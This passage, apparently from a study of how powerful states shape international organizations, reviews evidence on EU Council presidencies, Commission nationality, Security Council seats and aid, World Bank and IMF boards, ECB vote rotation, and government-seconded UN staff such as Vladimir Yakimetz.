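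Case studies give less support to the idea that chairs can shape the content of a law. Most find that governments resist a biased text. As chair in 2007, Germany gave up its own rather accommodating line on Russia to build a common EU position. The clearest exceptions are Germany in 1999, which steered a reform of farm policy close to its own plan, and France in 2000, which presented its own preferences as compromises while the Treaty of Nice was being negotiated. Both are among the largest members, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from holding the chair.

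### Meetings and programmes

The evidence on scheduling is more consistent. Häge took the Council's records of meetings from 1995 to 2014 and calculated what share of working-party time went to each of 17 policy areas every month. After removing long-term trends, the study split the remaining variation into three parts:

share due to presidencies = variation between presidencies ÷ (variation between presidencies + seasonal variation + everything else)

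This share was 37 per cent for research, 29 per cent for both telecommunications and development, and 28 per cent for fisheries. It should be close to zero if chairs only followed a timetable and reacted to events. In research, the typical deviation was almost a third of the average, so a subject that normally took 2 per cent of meeting time might get 1.4 per cent under one country and 2.6 per cent under another.

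The share was zero for environment. A single working party dealt with all the EU's internal environmental policy and met every week by convention, which left the chair little to rearrange. This exception suggests that members can remove the chair's scheduling power by fixing the timetable.

Häge calls the exercise a "hoop test". A result near zero would have ruled out scheduling power, but a positive result is only consistent with it, because a crisis that begins and ends within one presidency could have the same effect. A case study of disputed workplace-safety laws over 12 presidencies provides more direct evidence. Countries that treated the laws as a priority scheduled more meetings on them.

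Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, coded the presidency programmes of 1997 to 2017 by subject and found that the home government's priorities best explained what they emphasized. The effect was small, though. Vaznonytė's 2018 thesis on the same period, *Many Policies, Little Time*, covers 40 programmes and 21 policy areas. A one-standard-deviation rise in a government's attention to a subject went with a rise of 0.45 percentage points in that subject's share of the programme, about a tenth of the average share of just under 5 per cent.

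The same rise in the European Council's attention went with an increase of 1.45 points, about three times as much. A chair's agenda seems to follow what all the leaders are discussing more than what its own government wants. But until 2009 the same country chaired both bodies and may have influenced both agendas. A programme is also a statement of intent, which is weaker evidence than the meetings a chair held.

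### How other members contained Hungary

Governments that distrust an incoming Council presidency can prepare for it, as they did before Hungary's term in the second half of 2024. Hungary had repeatedly held up EU support for Ukraine. The EU opened membership talks with Ukraine and Moldova on 25 June, less than a week before Hungary took over from Belgium.

On 5 July Prime Minister Viktor Orbán flew to Moscow to meet Vladimir Putin on what he called a peace mission. Other leaders replied that Orbán had no mandate to speak for the EU. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, then decided to send officials instead of commissioners to the informal meetings that each presidency hosts at home. Several governments, including those of Sweden, Finland and the Baltic states, kept their ministers away from some of these meetings. Josep Borrell, the High Representative, moved the August meeting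 of foreign ministers from Budapest to Brussels. He could do this because the rotating presidency no longer chaired foreign ministers' meetings.

These measures deprived Hungary of publicity but not of its formal powers. It still chaired the Council's ordinary meetings. In October the Council approved a loan of up to €35 billion for Ukraine, which needed only a qualified majority. Hungary blocked a related plan to renew the sanctions on Russian state assets less often, which needed unanimity. Every member has a veto on such questions, so Hungary had the same power before its presidency began in July and after it ended in December.

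Häge describes a theory by the political scientist Mareike Kleine that a chair has authority only on issues where others believe it has nothing to gain. Nobody believed that of Hungary on Ukraine, so the chair gave Hungary little authority there. The same governments probably would not have snubbed France or Germany, and a dominant state in the chair might meet less resistance.

### The Commission and its unused rule

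The Commission has 27 members, one from each state, who serve five-year terms. Commissioners swear to take no instructions from governments. Each has one vote, and they can decide by simple majority.

Until 2004 the large states (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom) had two commissioners each, or ten out of 20 in a union of 15 members. When the present rule began that November, they had one each, or five out of 25. Their share of the posts fell from a half to a fifth, a much bigger redistribution than any the UN's desirable ranges have produced. They accepted this in the Treaty of Nice in return for more votes in the Council.

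The Lisbon Treaty went further and provided for a Commission with members from only two thirds of the states, starting in November 2014. That would now mean 18 commissioners. States would take turns on a strictly equal basis, and no state's total number of terms could differ from another's by more than one. Germany, like Malta, would go without a commissioner in about one term in three.

The rule has never taken effect, because the treaty also lets the European Council change the number of commissioners by unanimous decision. Irish voters rejected the treaty in June 2008, partly out of concern about losing their commissioner. The other governments promised that every state would keep one, Ireland approved the treaty in a second vote in 2009, and the European Council formally adopted the change in 2013. Voters in a small state thus stopped a rotation that would have treated all states alike,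 apparently because they preferred a guaranteed seat to the chance of seeing large states go without one.

### What a commissioner is worth

The best evidence that a commissioner's nationality matters comes from agriculture. The agriculture commissioner was the only one with sole responsibility for a specific fund, which took the largest share of the EU budget. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good*, compared countries' shares of the budget when one of their nationals held this post and when none did. Providing the commissioner raised a country's share of the whole EU budget by one percentage point on average, or about €850 million a year.

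Gehring and Schneider also checked whether the countries that got the post were already gaining before their commissioner arrived, and found no such trend. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that commissioners serve only the EU, but it applies to an unusual post, since most commissioners have no fund of this kind to allocate.

The study is also relevant to dominance because the six agriculture commissioners since 1995 have come from Austria, Denmark, Romania, Ireland, Poland and Luxembourg, and none from Germany, France, Italy or Spain. When one country's share of the budget rises by one percentage point, the other countries' combined share falls by the same amount. If each lost in proportion to what it received, a country with 15 per cent of the budget would lose about 0.15 points, or roughly €130 million a year. This is only an illustration, since the average gain does not show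 which countries' shares fell.

### Nationality among EU staff

The Commission also sets a "guiding rate" for the share of its staff from each country. Roberts worked out that these rates are close to the average of a country's shares of the EU's population, seats in the Parliament and seats in the European Council. Unlike the UN's desirable ranges, they do not depend on what a country pays. They are guidelines rather than quotas, and France, Germany and Spain have consistently been below theirs.

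Roberts found that forecasts for a country improve when more of its nationals work in the Commission's economics department. In the main estimates, each extra national reduced the squared error of the country's forecasts by about 2 per cent, and the typical error by about 1 per cent. For revenue forecasts, the gain was greatest for countries furthest below their guiding rate and disappeared for those far above it. Large economies benefited most. A shortage of German or French staff may therefore make the Commission worse at its job without making it any more independent.

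The improvement does not seem to come from people working on their own countries. The department generally avoids such assignments, and judging by surnames, none of its ten country-unit heads in 2024 covered their own country. Roberts randomly matched staff of one nationality with another country's forecasts 10,000 times. The real pairing produced a stronger effect than almost 99 per cent of the random pairings, so knowledge of a particular country appears to matter.

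The evidence on whether geographic balance lowers standards is mixed. Roberts cites one study which found that the Commission asked for less expertise in recruitment rounds with a nationality requirement, and another which found that EU agencies designed to include all members had no fewer scientifically trained experts. These figures exclude the national experts whom governments lend to the Commission.

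### Do large states lose influence?

These studies compare how well a country does in the chair and out of it, so none of them shows that large states have less influence because the presidency rotates. Warntjen's estimates remove each country's usual level of success. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the chair, but it also removes the information needed to see whether Germany or France had lost influence overall. The EU has also never had a permanent national chair to compare with the rotating one.

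There is better evidence that small states gain. Warntjen reports that Schalk and colleagues found that the chair's advantage did not depend on a country's voting power. If so, Luxembourg gets about the same boost as Germany, and that boost matters more to a country with few other ways to influence a law.

The boost lasts only six months, however, and with 27 members, each country's turn comes once every thirteen and a half years. In Warntjen's lowest estimate, a state's chance of beating the prediction rises from 14.5 to 30.8 per cent when it holds the presidency. If the same number of laws passed in every presidency, its average chance over a full cycle would be (26 × 14.5 + 30.8) ÷ 27, or 15.1 per cent, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Large states get this gain too. Even this figure may be too high, because the estimates come from a union of 15, and Häge notes later research suggesting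 that the chair's influence weakened after the 2004 enlargement.

Rotation stops a large state from holding the chair permanently, as Britain found when it could no longer delay the working-hours law, but it does little to limit large states' power as ordinary members. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have well over half of the EU's population, and any four or more states with over 35 per cent of it can block most laws by voting together. This gives large states much of their influence over EU law, whoever holds the chair.

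## Rotating seats beside permanent ones: the Security Council and the European Central Bank

The EU's Council presidency rotates equally among all members, but some organizations rotate only their weaker members, or rotate them more than the stronger ones. The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected members that rotate. On the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, central bank governors from the largest economies have a vote more often than the others.

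### A short stay on the Security Council

Each January, five countries begin two-year terms on the Security Council, replacing five others. A candidate needs two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. Africa and Asia usually have five of the elected seats, Latin America and the Caribbean two, Western Europe and countries such as Canada two, and Eastern Europe one. Within a region, some countries serve much more often than others. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, counted 16 years on the Council for both Brazil and Japan between 1946 and 2001, but two each for Paraguay and Sri Lanka.

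Elected members of the Security Council serve for two years, so their diplomats leave soon after learning its procedures and the long list of conflicts it deals with. The permanent members' diplomats take over files that their colleagues have handled for decades. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have also long drafted most of the resolutions on particular countries, so an elected member usually starts by commenting on someone else's text. It has more control as president of the Council, with some say over the agenda and the order of votes on amendments. But the presidency rotates monthly among all 15 members, so an elected member holds it only once or twice during its term.

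The voting rules seem to leave elected members with almost no power. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, imagines the members joining a coalition one at a time in random order, and gives the credit to whichever member makes it large enough to win. An elected member gets the credit only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. The probability of this is:

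84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! ≈ 0.0019

The three elected members can be chosen in 84 ways, the members who join earlier can be ordered in 8! ways and those who join later in 6! ways, out of 15! orders in all. Each elected member therefore has 84 × 8! × 6! / 15!, or about 0.19 per cent, of the voting power, and each permanent member has 19.6 per cent.

The index understates the practical value of an elected member's vote, because permanent members often agree, or at least don't use their vetoes. Even with all five in favour, a resolution needs four more votes, so seven elected members can block it by withholding their support. The United States also has reasons to want more than nine votes. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

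### What a seat brings in aid

Kuziemko and Werker tested whether the United States pays for these votes. They used figures on American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, and compared what each country received on and off the Council. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(aid) = β × (on the Council) + controls + country effect + year effect

As in the study of UN agencies' leaders, the last two terms remove each country's usual level and any change common to all.

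The estimate of β was 0.466, which means an increase of e^0.466 − 1, or 59 per cent, because the equation uses logarithms. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Development aid from UN agencies, tracked from 1960, rose by 8 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance.

The evidence is better when the Council's importance is taken into account. Kuziemko and Werker counted the *New York Times* articles each year that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, and sorted the years into three groups of roughly equal size:

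| Change in aid while on the Council | Least important years | Middle group | Most important years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States | −8% | +54% | +169% |
| From UN agencies | −10% | −6% | +53% |

Only the figures for the most important years are statistically significant. Countries campaign for a seat years in advance and cannot know whether their term will coincide with a crisis, so the pattern is hard to attribute to the kind of country that wins elections.

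The timing also suggests that the seat caused the rise in aid. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It was about 50 per cent higher in the election year and about double the usual level in the second year of the term, then fell back towards normal. This fall makes it less likely that the seat attracted aid by drawing attention to a poor country's needs, because that attention would probably outlast the term. The fall also cannot be explained by a government becoming less popular and losing both its seat and its aid, because elected members have to leave after two years.

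In dollars, Kuziemko and Werker estimated the average gain at $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In the most important years, the gains rose to $45 million and $8 million. The American figures match what the percentage increases would yield on average aid of about $26 million. A few very large recipients raise that average, so most members probably gained less.

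The percentages depend on how the study treats countries that received no aid. When Kuziemko and Werker left those cases out, the gain in American aid in the most important years fell from about 170 to 40 per cent, though it remained statistically significant. Members in the least important years appeared to get significantly less aid than usual, which vote buying does not explain. The study is therefore stronger evidence that members gain aid when the Council matters than it is of the size of that gain.

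Among the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF, the children's fund, gave members significantly more in important years, an increase of 63 per cent. All of UNICEF's heads up to the time of the study had been American, so the United States may have used the post to reward countries with a temporary seat. But one significant result among five agencies could be due to chance, and some of the money may have been American contributions set aside for particular projects.

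### Paying for membership or for votes

More aid to members does not show that they voted as the United States wanted. Dreher and colleagues collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015, including drafts that failed. They then divided elected members into those that always voted with the United States in a given year and those that disagreed at least once.

Members that always agreed received about 42 per cent more American aid than usual, and 51 per cent more in loans from both the IMF and the World Bank. Members that disagreed even once had no significant gain. The difference between the two groups was significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans. Membership alone raised American aid by about 18 per cent, much less than the 59 per cent in the earlier study. These figures are not directly comparable, because the later study covered different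 years and left out military aid.

Temporary Council members on good terms with Washington tended to get American aid, while less friendly ones got loans from the IMF and the World Bank, where voters could not easily trace the American role. American aid to Tanzania, which Dreher and colleagues class as fairly friendly, rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Guinea routinely voted against the United States in the General Assembly. When it won a Council seat in 2001, its American aid grew only modestly, but its World Bank money rose by $145 million. Guinea later voted for the resolution that gave Iraq a last chance to disarm before the American invasion.

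*Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2026) found that the route for aid also depended on Congress. Allies that supported the United States got more American aid only when the president's party controlled Congress. Other supporters got more World Bank lending only when government was divided. This suggests that an administration turns to an international organization when paying directly would be difficult at home.

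This evidence doesn't prove that money changed a vote. Dreher and colleagues controlled for how often a country agreed with the United States in the General Assembly, so general friendliness is an unlikely explanation. But a country's relations with the United States might improve for some other reason during its term, leading to both more aid and friendlier votes. The United States might also reward governments that would have supported it anyway.

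Researchers also dispute whether the seat benefits the country as well as its government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, found that members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent, relative to those of comparable countries, over the two-year term and the two years after it. They blamed the extra aid. Bashir and Lim (2013) found equally poor results among members whose aid had not risen, so something else about these countries may be responsible.

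### Shared seats at the World Bank and the IMF

The World Bank has a similar division between permanent and shared seats. Its board has 25 executive directors for 189 member countries, according to the World Bank's *Board Facts*. The largest shareholders each have their own director, and most other countries share directors. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, reports in *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) that one African director represents 23 countries and another represents 22. If 23 countries took two-year turns, each would hold the post once every 46 years. Angola, Nigeria and South Africa share a third seat, so each could hold it every six years.

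Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the World Bank's board received more than twice as much as others from its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, an average gain of $60 million. The gain was larger in years of high demand for loans, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. They thought informal boardroom habits explained this better than directors' votes.

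They found no significant effect on money from the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries. One likely reason is that the Association allocates much of its money by a formula based on staff ratings of countries' policies, which leaves directors less room to help their own governments. If so, the formula limits directors much as a fixed weekly timetable limited the chair's control over the EU's environmental meetings.

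A government that badly needs loans may try harder to get on the IMF's executive board, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of a seat. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, reduced this problem by studying two groups of African countries that rotate their directorships in a fixed order. A country's loans carried about four more conditions a year when it held the seat than when it did not.

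Luongo accepts that pressure from powerful members could also explain the overall increase in conditions. But the largest increases were in conditions that can help a government by protecting it from protest, either by weakening labour unions or by making the loan programme more popular. Conditions that the United States tends to favour, such as spending cuts and freer trade, did not rise significantly. Luongo argues that governments on the board accept the great powers' control of most IMF business in return for more say over their own loans.

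Other figures show more directly that a seat improves access. Executive directors took part in 10 of 19 loan negotiations (53%) with African countries that held a board seat at the time, but in only 34 of 196 (17%) with countries from the same groups that did not. This is a large difference, though it is based on a small number of cases.

### How often governors vote at the European Central Bank

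The ECB's Governing Council consists of six Executive Board members, who run the bank, and the governors of the national central banks in the euro area. Until 2015 every member had one vote. A limit of 21 votes took effect that year, when Lithuania became the 19th country to adopt the euro. The six board members always vote, and the governors share the other 15 votes in a monthly rotation.

The governors from the five countries that rank highest by the size of their economies and financial sectors share four votes. These countries are currently Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. All the other governors share 11 votes, however many of them there are. A governor's chance of voting in a given month is therefore:

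chance of voting = votes in the group ÷ governors in the group

| Period | Governors in the euro area | Five largest economies | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | 19 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 11 ÷ 14 = 78.6% |
| 2023–2025, after Croatia joined | 20 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 11 ÷ 15 = 73.3% |
| From 2026, after Bulgaria joined | 21 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 11 ÷ 16 = 68.8% |

Bulgaria's entry reduced the time governors in the larger group can vote from an average of 8.8 months a year to 8.25, while the average in the smaller group stayed at 9.6. The two groups voted almost equally often in 2015, and the gap has grown because every new member so far has joined the larger group. When a 22nd country adopts the euro, the ECB's statute will divide the governors into three groups, and those in the lowest-ranked group will vote half the time.

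In a given year, the number of months in which a governor can vote may depend more on the order of rotation than on the governor's group. Under the ECB's 2025 calendar, the German and Finnish governors each had ten voting months, while the Maltese governor had eight and the French governor had nine.

The Executive Board gained most from the change. It has 29 per cent of the votes under the rotation, compared with the 22 per cent it would have if all 27 members of the Governing Council voted today. The share of the five largest economies is 19.0 per cent instead of 18.5, and that of the other 16 is 52 per cent instead of 59. The large countries as a group therefore gained very little, though the rotation protects them from losing more voting power as the euro area grows. The ECB's rotation is milder than the US Federal Reserve's. On the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the head of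 the New York regional bank votes every year, the heads of the Chicago and Cleveland banks vote every other year, and the heads of the other nine vote every third year.

It is not clear that rotating votes has changed interest rates. The ECB's explainer *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014, updated 2026) states that neither the discussion nor the way of making decisions has changed. Governors without a vote still attend, receive all the documents and may speak, and the Governing Council takes most decisions by consensus. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) suggests that a chance to argue may matter as much as the formal vote.

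These are the views of the bank and of two officials in the euro area's central banking system, and neither account tests them. Consensus may depend partly on who could win a vote. Because the rotation starts from a random point in the list of central banks, researchers could test this by comparing decisions in months when more governors who favour higher rates have a vote with those in months when fewer do.

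The ECB weights votes on its own capital, profits and losses by each central bank's share of the paid-up capital, instead of using rotation. The Executive Board has no vote on these matters, and Bulgaria's share is about 1.2 per cent. Large countries thus accept nearly equal voting on interest rates, where the Governing Council usually seeks consensus, but have much greater weight when their own money is directly at stake.

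### Cheaper influence and better access

A dominant state can buy influence more cheaply in a small council than in a large assembly. Kuziemko and Werker's data cover about 97 developing countries in an average year. Paying each of them an extra $16 million would cost about $1.6 billion a year, while paying ten elected Council members the same amount would cost at most $160 million. This saving would exist even if the ten seats never rotated.

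Rotation can make influence cheaper still, because the buyer pays only while a country holds its seat. A government about to leave also has less reason to refuse an offer to protect its future standing on the Council. But a dominant state has to win over five new governments each year, and might find it easier to keep the same ten clients. The elected seats have always rotated, so we can't compare them with a permanent version.

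Only elected members rotate on the Council, while the ECB also requires Germany's governor to give up votes, though less often than Malta's over the long run. The ECB's rotation rules therefore rank members, but they keep the inequality within known limits, and Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's in any month when both have one.

The main argument for elected seats is that small states would otherwise be excluded. A seat gives them information, a chance to speak and something to bargain with. Luongo cites research by the political scientist Christoph Mikulaschek, who found that powerful members make policy concessions to get unanimous resolutions, and that elected members can use this to secure stronger peacekeeping operations in their own regions. For a country bordering a war, stronger peacekeeping may be worth more than $16 million. But a powerful state may not mind stronger peacekeeping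 there, so such a concession is weak evidence of dilution.

The dispute over Iraq in 2003 is a harder test because the United States clearly wanted the Council to authorize an invasion. It reportedly promised elected members "rich rewards" for their support, but the resolution never came to a vote. France had threatened a veto, so the elected members' reluctance may not have decided the outcome. Their refusal helped deny the United States a majority it could have claimed as political support, but the United States invaded anyway.

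## Secondment: staff lent and paid for by governments

UN staff are supposed to serve only the organization, unlike members of the Security Council, who openly represent their governments. But some staff are on loan from a government, which may have picked them, may be paying them, and will often decide their next job.

### Who chooses, pays, promotes and takes back

A government's influence over the officials it lends depends on the type of loan. An official on secondment to a UN-paid post joins the UN staff for a fixed period. Gratis personnel work for the UN while a government or other outside body pays them.

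| Type of staff | Who chooses the person | Who pays | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | The UN | The UN | The UN |
| Official on secondment to a UN-paid post | The government proposes or releases a candidate, and the UN appoints | The UN | The home government, unless it agrees to a longer loan |
| Officer lent free of charge | The government offers someone, and the UN accepts | The government | The home government |
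| Donor-funded junior officer | The donor usually pays only for its own nationals | The donor government | The officer can apply for UN jobs |

A government that chooses the official can send someone who already agrees with it. It then does not need to give instructions, so the ban on instructions in Article 100 of the Charter offers little protection.

Because the lending government pays seconded staff, poor countries can rarely afford to keep an officer in New York. The lender can also easily end a secondment by stopping the pay.

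Promotion and return probably matter most. A diplomat who spends three years at the UN and thirty in a foreign ministry has good reason to keep the ministry happy, even if nobody there makes a threat. This fits Kim and Gray's evidence on which international officials left in 1939. But a guaranteed job at home can also make an official more independent of UN managers, who then have less leverage.

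### The Soviet Union and Vladimir Yakimetz

The Soviet Union lent its nationals to the Secretariat instead of letting them make careers there. In January 1984 the *New York Times* quoted a senior UN aide, Emilio de Olivares, on the case of Vladimir Yakimetz, whose contract the UN had just let run out. Yakimetz, "like all Soviet employees of the Secretariat", was officially on secondment.

Yakimetz had first worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974. In 1977 the Soviet mission recommended him for a post in the Russian translation service, and the UN gave him a five-year contract, according to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987). He later moved to programme planning. In December 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year, on the condition that he was on secondment from the Soviet government.

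On 8 February 1983 the head of his office told Yakimetz that he wanted to keep him longer. Around the same time, the Soviet authorities were thinking of replacing Yakimetz with someone they had already chosen, and wanted him to train that person. He asked for leave to travel to Moscow to do this, but the UN refused. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States, and the next day he resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry.

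The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, put Yakimetz on special leave with full pay and then barred him from UN premises. The UN still promoted him in June, but in November it told him it would not extend his contract. The head of his office, who had been ready to recommend an extension, found it "extraordinary" that nobody had consulted him. Olivares told the newspaper that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

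Yakimetz took the case to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff disputes. Under a 1982 General Assembly resolution, staff with five years of good service were to get "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment, and he argued that he had received none. In a defence that differed from what Olivares had told the press, the Secretary-General accepted that no law prevented him from giving Yakimetz a new appointment, but said he had considered it and decided against it in the UN's interest. The tribunal believed him, and a committee of member states then asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

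The International Court of Justice (1987) answered two narrow questions and did not define secondment. It held unanimously that the tribunal had not avoided the issue of a legal bar, and by 11 votes to 3 that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. As the Court read the tribunal's judgment, the lending government must agree before the UN extends a secondment, but it cannot veto a career appointment for the same person.

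The American, British and Norwegian judges dissented. The American judge, Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, found no evidence that the Secretary-General had considered Yakimetz at all. He doubted that the UN could have been seriously considering Yakimetz for a permanent job while barring him from the cafeteria. He also objected to the tribunal's suggestion that officials who break with their country may be less suitable for the UN. He argued that changing nationality does not make anyone less competent or honest, and might even be a sign that an official wanted to avoid taking instructions.

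Schwebel's argument fits the facts better, since the UN's letter of December 1983 said Yakimetz's case differed from that of other staff because he was on secondment. The Soviet Union's wishes were on record, his own office wanted to keep him, and he lost his job. The Secretary-General had also heard from a second government that wanted a different outcome, so Soviet pressure may not explain everything. The dispute was also about who worked for the UN, not about policy. But other Soviet staff could see what might happen to them if they broke with Moscow, and any effect on their work would not have shown up in the staff figures.

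### Military officers free of charge

UN peacekeeping grew quickly in the early 1990s, and member states did not fund enough headquarters posts to run it, so some governments lent officers free of charge. On 1 November 1997 the Secretariat had 204 "type II" gratis personnel, a category that excluded interns, donor-funded junior officers and technical cooperation experts. The peacekeeping department had 130 of them, and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had 52. These figures come from the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), which lists staff by department and departure date but not by nationality.

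The lending government, not the UN, paid each officer's salary, so the arrangement favoured rich countries. It also bypassed normal recruitment and the desirable ranges. In the Assembly's budget committee, China complained that free staff upset the geographical balance, particularly in the peacekeeping department, according to a UN record of the debate. Whether or not anyone intended it, the system also gave rich states an incentive to keep the UN's budget tight, because they could fill the resulting gaps with their own officers.

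In September 1997 the budget committee approved restrictions on type II personnel without a vote, and the Group of 77 then withdrew an earlier draft. The Assembly adopted the restrictions as resolution 51/243. The Secretary-General could now accept type II personnel only for specialized work that the UN's own staff could not do, or as urgent help with a new or expanded task while the Assembly decided how to fund it, and could no longer accept them to save money. According to a press release from the United Nations (1997), the resolution also called for lent staff to be chosen transparently from as many countries as possible and to have the same obligations as other staff.

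The richer states accepted this but worried about the pace. The European Union did not want to disrupt the UN commission then dealing with Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Japan supported the change as long as the peacekeeping department could still function (United Nations, 1998). The United States strongly cautioned against moving fast. The Secretary-General also warned that a sudden withdrawal would "seriously jeopardize" the department's work, and at first planned to complete the withdrawal by the end of 1999. In April 1998 the head of peacekeeping announced a plan to finish a year earlier and open 106 posts to recruitment (United Nations, 1998).

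About 36 of those 106 posts would still need officers in active military or police service, according to another United Nations record. For these posts, the plan was to replace free loans with secondments that the UN paid for. Officers from poorer countries could now compete for the posts, but each officer's army or police force would still control his or her promotion.

Some lent staff also stayed under a new classification. The UN's emergency relief office expected to keep using a significant number of them for technical work, and the Secretariat moved them to type I, a category the new limits did not cover.

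The 1997 restrictions went further than most rules about nationality, because they closed a route into the Secretariat that the United States had wanted to keep open for longer. The lending governments lost access to the department that planned and supported missions, where their officers had worked. It is much less clear that they lost influence over peacekeeping, because the Security Council still decided where missions went and what they could do, and a French national still ran the department.

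### Gratis personnel today

In 2022 and 2023 the Secretariat used 6,166 gratis personnel, according to ACABQ, but about 81 per cent of them were interns. The figure includes everyone who worked at any time in those two years, so it is not comparable with the 204 people present on one day in 1997.

The number of type II personnel almost tripled from the previous two years. The Secretariat said it needed skills that its own staff lacked, such as training others to use heavy equipment or to deal with improvised bombs. The 1997 resolution allows this kind of specialized work.

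The number of governments and other bodies that provided type II personnel or technical cooperation experts grew from 19 to 57, although Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia still accounted for a third of these people. The type II personnel came from 86 countries, up from 45 in 2014–15.

### Paying for a first job at the UN

Donor-funded junior posts probably affect the UN's permanent staff more than loans of experienced officers do. Governments pay for young professionals, known as associate experts or Junior Professional Officers, to work at the UN. Most are nationals of the donor country, though a few donors, including Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, also sponsor people from other countries.

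The Secretariat's own entry route, the Young Professionals Programme, recruits by examination from unrepresented and underrepresented countries. It brings in about 50 people a year, while donors bring in about 180, according to the Global Observatory's *UN80*.

The donors' recruits start in temporary positions, but many stay. The Secretariat had 2,612 associate experts between 2014 and 2023, and 966 of them, or 37 per cent, became regular staff at some point. That is about 97 a year, almost twice the intake of the Young Professionals Programme. Of those who became regular staff, 88 per cent came from developed countries.

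Only 32 of the 966 were recruited to a geographical post on a contract that counts towards their country's desirable range. Thirteen of the 32 came from underrepresented countries, which include some of the largest donors. The programme can therefore occasionally improve the official figures while giving rich countries an advantage elsewhere.

The advantage arises because UN recruiters treat experience at the UN, or in the places where it works, as a sign of competence. A government that pays for someone's first two or three years gives that person a qualification that an equally able applicant from a poorer country may have no way of getting. A later hiring decision can therefore depend on who could pay for that experience, even if the donor asks for no favours and the recruiter judges the evidence fairly.

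Internships work in a similar way because the Secretariat does not pay its interns. From 2014 to 2023, 42 per cent of them came from China, the United States, France, Kenya and Germany. China and Germany support their own nationals financially. Kenya's place on the list is due more to the large UN office in Nairobi. In 2022–23, 63 per cent of internships were in New York, Geneva or Nairobi.

UN Volunteers, by contrast, receive a living allowance, and 91 per cent of them came from the Global South in 2024. Their work also counts as UN experience, which partly offsets the rich countries' advantage. The comparison suggests that the source of funding has a lot to do with who applies, though volunteers also do different work in different places.

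Some of the associate experts who stayed would have found UN jobs anyway, because they had been through a competitive selection, so the figures overstate how much donors gain by paying. A better test would compare associate experts with applicants who narrowly missed selection.

### Does nationality predict what officials do?

Governments would have less reason to pay for secondments if an official's nationality made no difference. But nationality can affect an official's career without affecting their loyalty.

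Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, studied how managers at the World Bank and the IMF decide who works with which country. They collected the backgrounds of 3,643 leaders of World Bank projects and 431 IMF resident representatives, who live in a member country for two or three years and deal with its government. For each year they listed every posting a person could have had, marked the real ones, and estimated:

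chance of posting = a + b × G5 + c × income + d × (G5 × income) + controls

G5 is 1 for nationals of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, and 0 for everyone else. Income is the logarithm of the country's economic output per person. If d is positive, being a G5 national improves an official's chances of a posting more in a rich country than in a poor one. The controls include whether the official comes from the country.

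At the IMF, but not at the World Bank, G5 nationals were more likely than others to go to richer countries and less likely to go to poorer ones. At both institutions, an advanced degree from one of 14 leading economics departments predicted a posting to a richer country. At the Bank, this held even after the researchers took account of how well officials' earlier projects had gone.

Their explanation is that governments judge an official by visible signs of status, so managers send the most prestigious people to the countries whose cooperation they most want. In interviews, staff confirmed that managers have the final say over postings. One World Bank manager had only recently persuaded an African government to accept an African project leader, after years of resistance. On this account, managers respond to other people's beliefs about nationality, whether or not those beliefs are true.

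Clark and colleagues found little evidence that managers place G5 nationals where their home governments have political interests. Neither a country's membership of the Security Council nor how often it voted with the United States made a significant difference to postings. However, they could not establish the nationality of 35 per cent of the World Bank officials and 20 per cent of the IMF ones, so they may have missed small effects.

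Lang and colleagues found that the ideology of IMF mission chiefs affected loan conditions, which is more direct evidence of how officials behave. The finding shows that officials working under the same rules are not interchangeable, but it does not show whether ideology matters more than nationality.

Some of the best-known research on secondment concerns national experts whom governments lend to the European Commission, and who usually stay on their home employer's payroll. For *The Compound Machinery of Government*, Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008) surveyed and interviewed current and former experts. They found that the experts' behaviour depended largely on their department in the Commission and their professional expertise, and that their loyalty to the Commission mostly faded after they went home. This suggests that officials' current jobs can affect their behaviour more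 than their nationality or who pays them. But the researchers relied on the experts' own accounts, and few people would admit to working for their government while at the Commission.

Evidence from other posts is less reassuring. Countries got more EU money when one of their nationals was agriculture commissioner, and UN agencies hired more people from their leaders' home countries. Nationality may therefore matter most where officials can give out money or jobs. But career incentives could explain part of the effect, since many commissioners are former national politicians who may want to return to politics at home.

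### What a nationality quota misses

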